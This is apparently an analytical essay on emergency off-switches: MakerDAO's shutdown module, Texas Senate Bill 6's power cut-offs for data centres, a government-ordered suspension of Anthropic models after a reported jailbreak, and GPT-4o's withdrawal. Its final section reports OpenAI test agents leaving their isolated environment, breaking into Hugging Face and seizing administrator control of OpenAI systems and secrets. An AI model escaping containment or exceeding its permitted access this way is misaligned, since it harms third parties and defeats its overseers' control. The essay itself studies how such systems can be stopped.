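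It is doubtful that holders would have used the module in a real emergency. The 2022 research note argues that an MKR holder who learned of a critical bug would do better to sell their MKR than to deposit it. At the note's price, somebody with 10,000 MKR could have got up to $15 million by selling early. If they had deposited it instead, they would have lost all of it, and the shutdown would still have failed unless others deposited another 140,000 MKR. According to the note, fire drills would probably not help much, because nobody in a drill has to choose between selling and saving the system.

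A companion note, *A new defence against governance attacks*, adds that holders would have had 48 hours to decide, possibly amid false reports, and that many large holders kept their tokens with custodians who could not release them that fast. A shutdown would also have inconvenienced everyone who used dai. The note proposes a cheaper switch. A minority holding, say, 50,000 MKR could block pending votes for a week, and the program would lock their tokens for a month instead of destroying them. This would give holders time to find out whether the attack was real before deciding on a full shutdown.

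The first note instead suggests considering whether to disable the module, partly because it was unclear when anyone should use it. That is a poor reason to remove an emergency switch, since its makers can rarely predict the emergency. The incentive to sell is a better reason. If nobody would pay to press the switch, it protects very little, and speculators can still exploit it.

Dai grew from roughly $100 million in early 2020 to nearly $10 billion two years later, but the governance proposals do not give its size, or harm to its users, as a reason for disabling the switch. Growth seems to have mattered in smaller ways. As more MKR became available to borrow, the threshold had to rise to keep attacks unprofitable. The switch also no longer covered the whole system as MakerDAO added to it. MakerDAO's *Emergency Spell for Emergency Shutdown Governance Vulnerability* (2023) proposed a repair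 because the switch could not remove the voters' authority over three contracts. One of them handled a type of collateral that MakerDAO was still considering in October 2021, long after it built the switch.

Sky still has ways of stopping parts of its system. Its "standby spells", prepared in advance, each do one thing without the usual delay, such as halting new loans or freezing a price feed. Another program, Protego, cancels votes that have not yet taken effect. But ChainSecurity's *Sky Protego Audit* explains that such measures first need enough votes. They work well against a bug but would probably fail against a buyer who already controls most of the votes, and guarding against such a buyer was half the reason for having the module.

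### Services that keep a pause button

Many other blockchain services let a small group pause them, which can limit the losses when a program goes wrong. In September 2021 a faulty update made the lending service Compound overpay its users by tens of millions of dollars. Its founder, Robert Leshner, spotted the problem quickly but said that nobody could turn off the payments and that any change would take seven days, so money kept going out, much as it had at Knight.

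A pause can save most of the money at risk. In October 2022 an attacker created about $570 million of new tokens on BNB Chain, a blockchain closely tied to the exchange Binance. The 26 operators then running it agreed to halt the network for several hours, and the attacker got away with only about $100 million. In May 2025 thieves took about $220 million from Cetus, an exchange on the Sui blockchain. Sui's operators froze around $160 million of it and then voted to take it back without the thieves' permission.

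Critics of both actions pointed out that a few dozen operators could do the same to anybody. This is a serious concern for customers who chose a blockchain because no company could seize their savings, even if the operators have so far acted only against thieves. Governments may also ask the operators to act against other people, and the operators can no longer reply that it is impossible.

Emergency powers can also benefit the people who hold them. In February 2025 Sky rushed through a proposal that it presented as protection against a hostile takeover. According to Protos' *Maker DAO drama flares amid proposal to tackle ‘governance attack’*, the proposal raised the amount that people could borrow against MKR from 50% of its value to 80%. The people who voted for it could then borrow more themselves, although the threat may have been real. PaperImperium, a long-standing member, complained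 that the proposal bypassed due process and more than doubled the credit available to MKR holders, and claimed to have been banned from Sky's forum. Blockworks' *Emergency Sky proposal sparks governance debate* reports that critics also thought the change made the system riskier.

MakerDAO had faced the opposite danger in October 2020, when a project called B.Protocol used borrowed tokens to swing a vote. If outsiders could borrow enough votes for a few minutes, they could also use MakerDAO's instant stops against it. The Chain Bulletin's *MakerDAO Initiates Executive Vote On Flash Loan Attacks* describes the response, which holders approved. The changes removed two of those stops, including the one that froze price feeds, and lengthened the delay before a vote took effect from 12 hours to 72. Four years later, the standby spells restored some of those powers.

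One way to limit the danger is to give the holder of the switch very little other power. The DAO behind the Ethereum Name Service, which sells readable addresses for blockchain accounts, worried that somebody could buy control of its votes for less than its treasury was worth. As a stopgap, it assigned 3.8 million votes to a contract that can only vote "Against". Whoever controls that contract can use those votes to obstruct a proposal but not to spend money.

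A team can also let its power to pause the code expire. Balancer, a trading service, let its team pause each pool of money only for a limited time after launch, so that customers would not have to trust the team for ever. In November 2025 an attacker stole more than $100 million from pools with a flaw in their code. Balancer paused the pools it still could, but many had been running for years and could no longer be paused.

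## Texas Senate Bill 6: a power switch for data centres

A program on a blockchain can survive the loss of any one computer, but a large AI model needs a building full of specialised chips, and the biggest of these buildings use as much electricity as a city. Whoever supplies the power can stop the chips without a password or any knowledge of the software. In June 2025 Governor Greg Abbott of Texas signed Senate Bill 6, a law that lets the people who run the state's grid cut power to many new data centres. Inside Climate News' *Texas Grid Operators and Regulators Iron Out New Rules for Data Centers* mentions its nickname, the "kill switch". Legislators wrote the law to prevent blackouts, and it allows a disconnection only when the grid is short of power, whatever the computers are doing.

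### How much electricity data centres use

Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated for the US Department of Energy that American data centres used 176 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2023, a constant draw of about 20 gigawatts (GW). That was 4.4% of the country's electricity and three times their 2014 use. The laboratory expected them to use between 325 and 580 terawatt-hours by 2028. The Electric Power Research Institute, which utilities largely fund, estimated that data centres in Texas used about 22 terawatt-hours in 2023, or 2.5 GW on average. These figures cover every kind of data centre and predate much of the AI building boom. Servers with AI chips accounted for roughly a quarter of the national total.

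Requests for power have grown much faster than use. The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) runs the grid that serves most of the state. *Large Load Update* (Henry) reports that the demand ERCOT was studying from large new users rose from just under 72 GW to over 200 GW in 11 months of 2024 and 2025. By August 2026 it was 474 GW, about 90% of it for data centres. The most Texas has ever used at once is 91 GW, on 22 July 2026, according to *Texas Governor Halts Data Center Grid Connections Pending Audit* (Casper, 2026).

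Most of those data centres will probably never be built. Developers often apply in several places for one project, and the state regulator, the Public Utility Commission of Texas (2025), calls the result "phantom" load in its slides. *As data centers seek to tap Texas’ energy, grid regulators are close* (Cobler, 2026) reports that ERCOT considers the forecasts based on these requests wrong. ERCOT sorted the projects into tiers in September 2026. National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads* reports that 204 of them, totalling 66.4 GW, provisionally reached the top tier, while ERCOT excluded 373 others from its first group study. The top-tier projects alone would add load equal to nearly three-quarters of the state's record demand.

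### Who can cut off a data centre, and when

ERCOT decides when the grid is in an emergency and how much demand must be cut. It owns no power lines, so local utilities make the cuts, under a general rule in Public.Law's *Tex. Utils. Code Section 38.076*. The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 6* adds three ways to reduce large users' demand, which ERCOT would normally use in the order below.

| What happens | Sites affected | Warning | What the site does |
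|---|---|---|---|
| ERCOT calls on sites that it pays to use less | Volunteers of at least 75 megawatts (MW) | At least 24 hours | Reduces its use until the emergency ends |
| ERCOT has the utility give the site an order | New or expanded sites, generally of 75 MW or more, with backup for at least half their demand | "Reasonable notice" | Runs its backup generators or reduces its use |
| ERCOT orders general power cuts, and the utility cuts off the site | Sites on high-voltage lines that connected after 2025 | The utility consults the site if it can | Nothing, because the utility can do it |

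By ERCOT's rule of thumb, about 19,000 Texas homes use 75 MW at peak. ERCOT can give the order in the second row only after it has used nearly all the reserves it buys on the market. The rule in the last row has no minimum size, although press reports often give one. Butler Snow's *Texas Legislature Adopts New Law Regarding Large Load Interconnection and Operation* also reads it as covering all such sites except critical ones, such as plants where an outage would endanger life. The utility must have the necessary equipment in place before the site connects. The law doesn't specify the type of equipment, but a breaker that the utility can open remotely would be enough.

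A data centre with enough backup power can obey the order in full while its AI carries on running, and if the utility cuts the line, the generators start automatically. That suits ERCOT, which needs only the electricity. Officials trying to stop an AI system would also have to turn off the generators, which are on private land. They could wait for the fuel to run out, but many data centres keep a day or two of diesel on site and have contracts for more. Pollution limits still apply under the law and may restrict how long the generators can run.

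The regulator has been stricter with data centres that share a site with an existing power station. It unanimously approved the first such arrangement in April 2026, for a data centre at a wind farm. E&E News' *Texas regulators let data center tap existing wind farm* reports that the data centre's service could be cut off with an hour's notice or less. Utility Dive describes a second case, a 260 MW AI data centre that was the second planned for its wind farm. An order of 23 July requires it to be able to shed its entire load within 30 minutes, by physically opening a breaker if necessary. ERCOT should give 60 minutes' warning "when practicable", and the site is not allowed to take payment for these cuts.

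The two data centres together would use about 525 MW, roughly twice what the wind farm can generate. Crusoe, the developer, and Ensign, the intended operator, objected that shutting down the whole site was disproportionate, since the first data centre already had to stop in an emergency. The commissioners replied, in effect, that if the second kept running, it would use the wind power that the first had released for everyone else.

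Thirty minutes is fast for shutting down a site of that size, but software can do a lot of damage in that time. Knight Capital's faulty router did all its damage in 45 minutes, so a half-hour shutdown after an hour's warning would have come too late.

### The rules in December 2026

Few data centres can yet be subject to the forced cut-off, because it covers only sites that connected after 2025, and ERCOT paused approvals in the summer for data centres of 75 MW or more to start drawing power. National Law Review found no public sign by late November that approvals had resumed. On 3 August 2026 Abbott ordered an audit of the data centres waiting to connect. ERCOT's reports are due on 10 December, and the commission plans to discuss them a week later. The commission is also taking comments until 14 December on a standard contract for large users.

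National Law Review's account does not mention any data centre that ERCOT or a utility has cut off under the law. Before the law passed, ERCOT had last ordered general power cuts in February 2021, so the switch can go years without being needed. In that time a breaker can seize up or a phone number can go out of date, and the law sets no timetable for testing the breaker or checking the number.

The power to refuse a connection has had a clearer effect so far. When the commission asked 377 data-centre firms about their water and electricity use, only 28 replied, according to Jacobs in *Texas hits pause on 1,800 data center projects to scrutinize power*. Abbott then ordered that no project could connect until it supplied the information. By 5 November, ERCOT had answers from 93% of 465 projects.

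### Why Texas could pass it

During the freeze of February 2021, millions of Texans lost power, many for days, and the state counted 246 deaths. After that, politicians would have found it easy to justify cutting power to data centres before neighbourhoods.

Texas also has unusual freedom to decide this, because its main grid lies within the state and largely outside federal control. PJM, the grid operator for much of the Midwest and East Coast, proposed a similar plan that would have made big new users arrange extra power or risk being the first to lose it. Fox 32 Chicago's *Feds reject parts of plan aimed at protecting Chicago electricity customers* reports that federal regulators rejected that part of the plan in October 2026, on the grounds that states should decide whom to cut off first. One of the regulators, David Rosner, still thought that non-critical data centres should lose power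 before ordinary customers.

The forced cut-off was also limited to new sites. A company that has not yet connected may accept a breaker as a condition of getting power, whereas one that has been running for ten years would be giving up something it already has. Exempting established sites made the law easier to pass but left a large gap in its coverage.

The industry's gains were mainly about money and timing. The bill as introduced would have imposed minimum transmission charges on customers with their own generation, but the final law only orders a study of how to share transmission costs. A House committee draft offered faster connection to sites that agreed to reduce their use on ERCOT's orders for at least ten years, but the House dropped that offer. The Texas Tribune's *Bill that gives Texas increased oversight of largest energy users* (2025) quotes the Data Center Coalition, an industry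 group, as appreciating the changes to the bill.

More concessions followed once the regulator began writing the detailed rules. Its March 2026 draft included a non-refundable fee of $50,000 per megawatt, which would have cost a 1,000 MW site $50 million (Boldt, 2026, *Texas Senate Bill 6 Update*). The final version in September dropped the fee and gave developers more time to start using their power (DiGangi, 2026, *Texas PUC adopts softened rules on data center interconnection*). But the cut-off stayed in the law. An outage of a few hours every few years costs a developer much less than a fee on every megawatt or a long wait to connect, so the industry had good reason to use its influence on other issues.

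### When a sudden stop endangers the grid

On the evening of 10 July 2024, a fault on a high-voltage line in northern Virginia caused six brief voltage dips within 82 seconds. About 1,500 MW of demand, all from data centres, then dropped off the grid. A review by the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which sets reliability standards for the continent's grids, found that the data centres' own protective equipment had switched them to backup power and that no utility had disconnected them. Some of this equipment was set to keep a site on backup after three dips in a minute, until a person reconnected it by hand.

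Supply and demand on a grid have to match at every moment. When a lot of demand disappears, generators speed up and voltage rises. If either rises too far, power stations disconnect to avoid damage, so a surplus of power can lead to a blackout. The rise in Virginia was modest, and operators brought the voltage down by switching off equipment that had been raising it. But nobody had planned for so many large customers to disconnect at once, and the sites are getting bigger.

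The Texas grid is smaller than the one Virginia belongs to, so the same loss would disturb it more. ERCOT has estimated in its studies that the grid can safely lose at most about 2,600 MW of demand at once. Henry counts 80 projects on ERCOT's list that are each expected to use more than 1,000 MW, and losing any three of them together would exceed that limit.

In July 2026 the Texas regulator therefore approved "ride-through" rules, which require data centres to stay connected through short disturbances, although Texas still wants them to disconnect when told to. *Texas PUC approves ‘ride-through’ rules for data centers* (DiGangi, 2026) reports the regulator's staff's argument that the danger grows with every large computing site that connects. An industry representative in E&E News' *Texas approves grid standards to keep data centers online* put the cost at $500,000 to $1 million per megawatt,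 and large users disputed ERCOT's authority to impose the rules.

Anyone trying to stop AI across a whole state by cutting off its electricity would face the same physical limit. If officials disconnected 10,000 MW of data centres in blocks of 500 MW, with five minutes between blocks for power stations to adjust, the last block would lose power 95 minutes after the first. That is quick enough to stop a company that is draining a river, but it may be too slow for software that can copy itself to another state, especially as the first cuts would serve as a warning.

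### Data centres that make their own power

A utility cannot cut power to a data centre that was never connected to the grid. Early in 2026 the research firm Cleanview counted 46 planned American data centres whose developers intended to build their own power supply, with a combined capacity of about 56 GW, or about 30% of all planned capacity. Many of these will never open, and some will also use the grid, but 30% is a large share for an approach that was rare two years earlier. *Texas’ First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX’s $24B Starbase* (Kern, 2026) gives the example of a plant that Chevron is building in Texas to supply Microsoft without any grid connection.

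The state's rules encourage data centres to install their own power supply. Abbott's pause on grid connections exempted projects that brought their own power, so a developer in a hurry had a reason to buy gas turbines. Chris Talley of the firm GridTracker wrote on LinkedIn that the July wind-farm order essentially requires "full backup capacity". He later told Utility Dive that he meant enough to run the site off the grid for a meaningful time, and called this an untested assumption. If he is right, a rule meant to make data centres easier to cut off from the grid will lead them to install equipment that keeps them running after they are disconnected.

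A company that owns a gas power station still needs a pipeline, which another company can shut, and a permit to pollute the air. In September 2026, Abbott told the state's environmental agency to stop issuing these permits for data centres until ERCOT finished its audit. La Nación's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers* reports that campaigners soon found some construction permits still going through. The agency suspended those permits, shut down its automated filing system and made companies apply on paper. It resumed normal permitting on 16 November, eight weeks after the order and before the audit was complete. The freeze applied to new permits, so it would not have turned off a plant that was already running.

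### Does scarcity make an outside switch more likely?

The growth of data centres has already made a power switch politically more likely. In a June 2026 poll cited by KSL's *Texas governor orders pause on new data center approvals pending audit*, only a third of Americans approved of the pace of data-centre construction. New York imposed a moratorium on large data centres in July. Abbott, who had promoted Texas to the industry, ordered his own pause in August but still lost the November election to Gina Hinojosa, who had promised to keep approvals on hold until legislators passed new laws. Holland & Knight's *RTOs/ISOs Answer FERC's Large-Load Orders* (2026) reports that by December six other American grid operators had filed proposals for large users, including rules on when to reduce their power.

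Senate Bill 6 is some evidence against the Production Web scenario, in which companies use up land, water and air while governments fail to intervene. People who shared a grid with the data centres objected while most of the projects were still only applications. ERCOT is also better placed than a company director to use an off-switch, because it can measure a shortage directly, loses no sales when a data centre is cut off, and may have to black out homes if it hesitates.

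But the same scarcity gives companies a reason to leave the grid, which weakens the switch. They then put more pressure on gas, water and clean air, which neighbours also share, but no single operator monitors those resources from second to second or can cut off a user within half an hour. Growing resource use will probably produce more outside switches, and they will work best on the companies that depend most on everyone else. Texas could narrow the gap by making a way to stop on-site power plants a condition of their permits, before the plants are built. Senate Bill 6 does not require this for sites that never connect to the grid.

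Neighbours also need to know how much energy and water each data centre uses. ERCOT has asked the developers of more than 400 projects for permission to publish the individual figures. By 3 December the developers of six projects had indicated that they were willing, according to KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026).

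## Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026: an 18-day shutdown by government order

On 12 June 2026 the US government sent Anthropic a letter, and within five hours of receiving it the company had taken its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, offline for every customer in the world. A government can also stop an AI system without the company's help by cutting the power, but in this case the data centres kept their power and Anthropic's older models kept working.

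### From release to shutdown

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. Both used the same model but had different safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against dangerous requests about hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic limited it to a small number of trusted organisations so they could find and fix weaknesses in software before attackers found them.

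Anthropic and the government already distrusted each other. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) describes a dispute earlier in the year over the Pentagon's use of Anthropic's models, which ended when the administration ordered federal agencies to stop using them. Officials later approved a list of 111 organisations that could use an earlier version of Mythos. Anthropic then told the officials it had added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecoms company that the administration suspected of having ties to China. The National Security Agency (NSA) was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

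On Thursday 11 June Andy Jassy, the chief executive of Amazon, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent that Amazon's researchers had found a jailbreak (a way around the safeguards) in Fable 5. Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest investors. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that officials tried for hours early on Friday to get Anthropic to withdraw the model, without success. At 1 p.m., according to a source at the company, the government gave it 90 minutes to take both models down. Both were still up when the deadline passed.

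The letter, from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, arrived at 5:21 p.m. From then on Anthropic needed a licence to give any foreign national access to either model, including foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not tell which of its users were foreign, so it shut out everyone, and by about 10 p.m. both models were offline.

Anthropic sent engineers to Washington that weekend. *How the world's top AI models were revived* (Axios, 2026) cites a US official who said the company arrived wanting to prove it had already solved the problem. The NSA and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's AI testing body, judged the changes inadequate and asked for more. Anthropic trained a new filter that, by its own figures, blocks the reported method more than 99% of the time. Blocked requests go to an older model.

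On 26 June the Commerce Department allowed a set of vetted US organisations to use Mythos 5 again. On 30 June, 18 days after the order, Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

### What each side said about the flaw

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, gave the government's account on X the day after the shutdown. According to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), he said a trusted partner had shown a way past the safeguards that separated the public model from the full hacking abilities of Mythos. He said officials asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and Amodei refused. Sacks argued that a bypass that let people operate a cyberweapon could hardly be minor. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, cites a Politico report that officials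 called the controls a last resort after hours of pleading.

Anthropic described a much smaller problem. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company wrote that the letter gave no specific details of the danger and that officials had offered only verbal evidence. The company said the flaw was narrow and had exposed a few minor, already known weaknesses that rival models could find without any bypass. Anthropic later tested several other models, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and all of them could reproduce the most serious result in Amazon's report.

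In both accounts, officials asked Anthropic to take the model down, and Anthropic left it up. The accounts differ on how serious the flaw was and on whether the company had been told enough to fix it. Anthropic has published more evidence on the flaw's seriousness, although it ran the tests itself. It also showed Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, a security expert, who told Axios that the government's reaction seemed "way out of line" with the contents.

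The government has not published the tests it says it ran. It responded to the comparison with rival models by saying that none of them was as capable as Mythos. A small gap in the safeguards of a very capable model may be more worrying than the same gap in a weaker one, because somebody might widen it. But that would be a reason to look for a wider gap, and Anthropic says nobody had found one.

Anthropic also had a lot of money at stake. It had just filed to sell shares to the public, investors had valued it at $965 billion, and withdrawing its best product would have helped its competitors. A firm that sincerely thought the alarm was false would have refused, but so would a firm protecting its sales, so Anthropic's motive can't be inferred from the refusal alone. Two days earlier, Amodei had published an essay arguing that governments should be able to block a model if outside testing found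 unacceptable risks. He also asked for protection against arbitrary decisions, as Rozenshtein (2026) notes in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*.

The letter added the threat of criminal and civil penalties. Anthropic still thought the government was wrong, but it now had more to lose by keeping the models up than by taking them down.

### How an export law became an off-switch

Export controls restrict what American companies may send abroad. They also cover "deemed exports", in which somebody gives controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States, since the foreigner could take it home. The Commerce Department can impose a licence requirement on a single company immediately by sending it a private notice called an "is informed" letter. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that the department has often sent such letters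 to makers of chips and chip-making equipment, usually about particular Chinese customers. It had never before used one to cut off all foreigners.

An official could issue the letter quickly because it needed no public notice. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, later told a House committee that it also needed no sign-off from other departments, according to S&P Global (2026). There was also no purpose-built alternative. An executive order of 2 June had set up only a voluntary review of new models before release, and lawmakers did not introduce the AI Kill Switch Act until July.

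It is doubtful that the law allowed this. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the rule Lutnick cited concerns military-intelligence users in certain countries, such as China, Russia and Venezuela. His order also covered Canadians and Britons. Freifeld of Reuters reported that Lutnick justified the order by citing the risk that someone would divert the models to military-intelligence users in countries of concern. That risk could explain a ban extending well beyond those countries, but it is a weak justification for a worldwide one.

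The other difficulty is that using a hosted model may not be an export. A customer types a question and receives an answer, while the model weights stay on servers that Anthropic controls or rents. The department had long treated cloud computing as a service outside the rules, and in 2016 it wrote that merely having potential access to a technology does not count as receiving it.

The government's best reply is that a foreign laboratory could distill the model by asking it a vast number of questions and training a copy on the answers. The Harvard essay offers a close parallel that weakens this reply. A skilled programmer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from a finished program, yet the rules don't treat giving the finished program to a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export.

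Rozenshtein, writing before the letter became public, was more sympathetic. He thought particular answers, such as those that would help someone build a cyberweapon, might count as controlled technology. But he noted that the House of Representatives had passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that existing law did not cover it.

A customer, the legal technology company Legion, sued on 23 June, and the government lifted the controls a week later. In late July, Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, still considered the legal question unsettled. The order might not have survived in court, but it worked at the time because Anthropic chose to obey first and argue afterwards. A firm with no offices, staff or money in the United States would have had much less reason to obey.

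### Why everybody lost access

Anthropic could stop the models quickly because it controlled access to them. Some customers used them through other companies' clouds, but Anthropic only had to ask those companies to cut off access. LBC reports that it asked Amazon's cloud business to revoke access for "all users in all regions". Nobody could withdraw GLM-5.2 this way, because the Chinese company Z.ai released the model's weights within days of the ban, which let others run their own copies.

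Five hours is fast for a worldwide withdrawal. Stopping just part of the service was harder.

| What to stop | Could Anthropic do it on 12 June? |
|---|---|
| One kind of request | Not reliably. The new filter came later, and it also blocks more harmless coding requests |
| One customer | Yes. It had cut off a telecoms company some weeks earlier when the government asked |
| Use from one country | Roughly. It already blocked access from China, but people can disguise their location |
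| Use by foreign nationals | No. It had no reliable way to check nationality |
| A whole model | Yes, in under five hours |

The order required Anthropic to block users by nationality, which it could not do. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, explains that people sign up for a hosted model with little more than an email address. Even exact location data would not show that an engineer in a San Francisco office was a foreign national. According to the law firm HSF Kramer, Anthropic has since changed its privacy policy so that it may collect users' nationality. This could make a narrower stop possible next time.

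Officials may not have wanted a narrower stop. The US official who spoke to Axios said that Amodei called Lutnick that night after realising the letter effectively meant taking the models offline, and Lutnick replied that this was the goal. If so, the nationality rule worked as intended, as a legal route to a total shutdown. It was still a poor match for the problem, because the fault lay in what Fable 5 would answer, and an American criminal could have exploited that as easily as a foreign one.

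The partial return on 26 June used a simpler method, a list of approved organisations. The letter, which Tech Policy Press quotes, also covered those organisations' foreign employees. The department could probably have attached a similar list to its first order, because Mythos 5 had few users and Anthropic knew who they were.

Rasser proposes settling such choices in advance. Under his scheme, a narrow flaw would lead to a repair and closer monitoring, and a moderate one to restricted access and better record-keeping. Only an acute threat would justify an emergency order, after a review lasting no more than 72 hours. Lutnick acted sooner than that, about a day after Jassy's call, but Rasser argues that a claim should be checked before hundreds of millions of people lose a service. Anthropic has begun working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google to draft a scale for the severity of jailbreaks.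 One of its measures would be how much a jailbreak lets an attacker do beyond what existing tools allow. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's finding would have scored very low on that measure.

### Who paid for it

Customers lost a product that some had started using that week. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warned that companies might be using the models in their own tools without realizing it, especially if their software automatically adopted the latest version. Legion, which has staff in Canada, told the court that losing access was eroding its viability. Legion had reason to stress its losses because it was suing for relief, but its complaint suggests that a firm can quickly come to rely on a new model.

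Security teams lost a tool for finding weaknesses in software. More than 80 security leaders signed a letter calling the shutdown reckless, according to *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, by Raffi Krikorian, the chief technology officer of Mozilla. Mozilla's Firefox team had fixed 271 bugs in a single release with the help of an earlier version of Mythos.

Allied governments discovered that Washington could take away a system they used for their own security. The French presidential candidate Bruno Retailleau wrote that a country dependent on others for technology can be "unplugged overnight", according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*. A week before the shutdown, the White House had told its own agencies to make sure that no company could disable an AI system on which American forces depend. Foreign ministries could conclude that their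 own contracts needed similar protection. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, told Axios that the order made the government's programme for selling American AI abroad look irrelevant (*Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls*, 2026).

The lasting harm to Anthropic may be to its reputation. In October, the company warned investors in its share prospectus that the government might do something similar again, according to Reuters' *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). Kessler told Congress that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they ignore the voluntary review. That knowledge may make the next company more willing to withdraw a model when officials first ask, whether or not the officials are right.

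### Did the shutdown make anyone safer?

Krikorian argues that the shutdown made people less safe. He writes that attackers could turn to other models with similar abilities, while defenders lost the model best suited to finding flaws first. He cites tests by the UK's AI Security Institute in which OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed a simulated cyberattack in two of ten attempts and the earlier version of Mythos did so in three. CEPA, a think tank on US-European relations, adds that the filter that officials demanded hinders legitimate repair work, since defenders and attackers often ask a model for the same things.

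These arguments partly weaken each other. If rival models are nearly as good, defenders could have used them too, and they still had Anthropic's older models. If Mythos is far better than anything else, defenders did lose something important, but letting attackers use it was also dangerous. The bugs Firefox fixed are evidence of what such a model can do over months, but they don't measure what anyone lost in 18 days. The shutdown probably hurt both defenders and attackers, and nobody has shown which it hurt more.

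The government's defenders reply with an argument about timing. Loveless, in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, describes a sweeping suspension as the cautious choice, because officials can stop the export first and settle the technical arguments later. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, explains that nobody can recall a dangerous ability once it has spread, so a government that waits for proof may act too late. A suspension can be lifted, as this one was after 18 days, and customers can then use the model again.

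That is a good reason to stop first when the danger is new and grave, but a weaker one when the same ability is already available elsewhere. Hoefer says the real policy decision is whether to stop any model with a dangerous ability or to consider what the model adds to what is already available. The first rule would stop far more models. Hoefer expects governments to drift towards it because it is easier to apply, since officials don't need to know what every rival can do.

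### Stopping a product three days old

The shutdown is better evidence that a government can stop a model than that it would stop something people need. Fable 5 had been on sale for three days, and most of its customers could go back to the model they had used the week before. Luna, the agent that runs the San Francisco shop, used Claude Sonnet 4.6, which the order did not cover. Even a company running on Fable 5 could have switched to Opus 4.8 or a competitor's model and kept trading, though perhaps less well.

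If Fable 5 had been managing warehouses and paying suppliers for three years, and the staff who once did the work had left, the same letter would have stopped deliveries and wages on a Friday night. Lutnick might have hesitated to send it, and Anthropic would have had a stronger case for refusing. Almost nobody had relied on Fable 5 for more than a few days when the government ordered it withdrawn, but allies, security experts and members of both parties in Congress still objected. It is unclear how much that pressure hastened the reversal, since Anthropic had also changed the product.

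### GPT-4o, which users brought back

OpenAI had learned the year before how people react when they lose a model they are used to. On 7 August 2025 it launched GPT-5 and removed several older models from the ChatGPT menu, including GPT-4o, which had been available since May 2024. OpenAI wanted to replace a confusing list of models with one system that would adjust its reasoning time to each question.

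Many users were upset. Some had built their working habits around GPT-4o, and others regarded it as a friend and found its replacement cold. Within about a day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to bring it back for paying customers and admitted that the company had underestimated how much people valued it. Paying customers had it back within days. Altman also promised plenty of notice before any future withdrawal.

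No government was involved, and OpenAI did not present the withdrawal as a response to danger. That makes the reversal more telling in one respect, because users only had to say they missed the product, even though OpenAI had a newer model it considered better. Critics had long complained that GPT-4o flattered people and encouraged unhealthy attachment, and some of the users most attached to it were also the most determined to keep it. If OpenAI had withdrawn the model to prevent that harm, the people it was trying to protect would have been among the loudest objectors.

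On 29 January 2026 OpenAI again announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT, this time on 13 February, and it kept to that date despite further protests. It said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day, and that it had used complaints from August to make its newer models warmer and let people adjust their tone. More than 800 million people used ChatGPT each week, so 0.1% could still mean several hundred thousand users.

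## OpenAI and Hugging Face, July 2026: agents that ran for days before being stopped

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI needed to stop some agents it was testing on its own computers. Unlike GPT-4o, which users fought to keep because they had come to rely on it, these agents had no customers, and stopping them would have done little more than delay OpenAI's research. They kept running because the people who could have stopped them did not understand what was happening.

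In July, agents that OpenAI was testing left their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The test was meant to measure their hacking ability, so OpenAI had left out some of the safeguards it uses in its products.

### From the first sighting to the disclosure

On 26 August OpenAI published *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) alongside a longer technical report. The following dates come from those two documents and Hugging Face's account. Times are in UTC.

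| Date in 2026 | What happened | Time until OpenAI began halting its tests |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | 54 days |
| 27 June | A security alert leads on-call staff to the tests, and they advise that a stop is not required | 22 days |
| 5 July | OpenAI opens a security incident after agents overload an internal service | 14 days |
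| 7 July | Hacking tests resume | 12 days |
| 11 July | The intrusion into Hugging Face begins | 8 days |
| 13 July | Hugging Face shuts the agents out | 6 days |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the attack without knowing whose agents they were | 3 days |
| 19 July, 12:03 | OpenAI receives an alert about odd activity in its own network | 5 hours 34 minutes |
| 19 July, 17:37 | OpenAI begins halting the tests | None |
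| 20 July | OpenAI finds that its agents were behind the attack | Already halting |
| 21 July | OpenAI says so publicly | Already halting |

The alert on 19 July arrived just after 5 a.m. on a Sunday in San Francisco, where OpenAI is based. Over the next five and a half hours, more than seven times the length of Knight Capital's accident, the agents gained administrator control over part of OpenAI's own computing systems. They also read 956 stored secrets, including credentials from the company's security monitoring tool, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*.

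OpenAI still had more to shut down after halting the first tests. It blocked new runs of that test by 20 July, and on 23 July staff reported that they had shut down all work using the family of models mainly responsible. The company stopped all training and use of the main model on 25 July, then found another saved version from the same family on 29 July and shut that down too. Although OpenAI controlled the models and the systems they ran on, it needed ten days to track down everything it wanted to stop.

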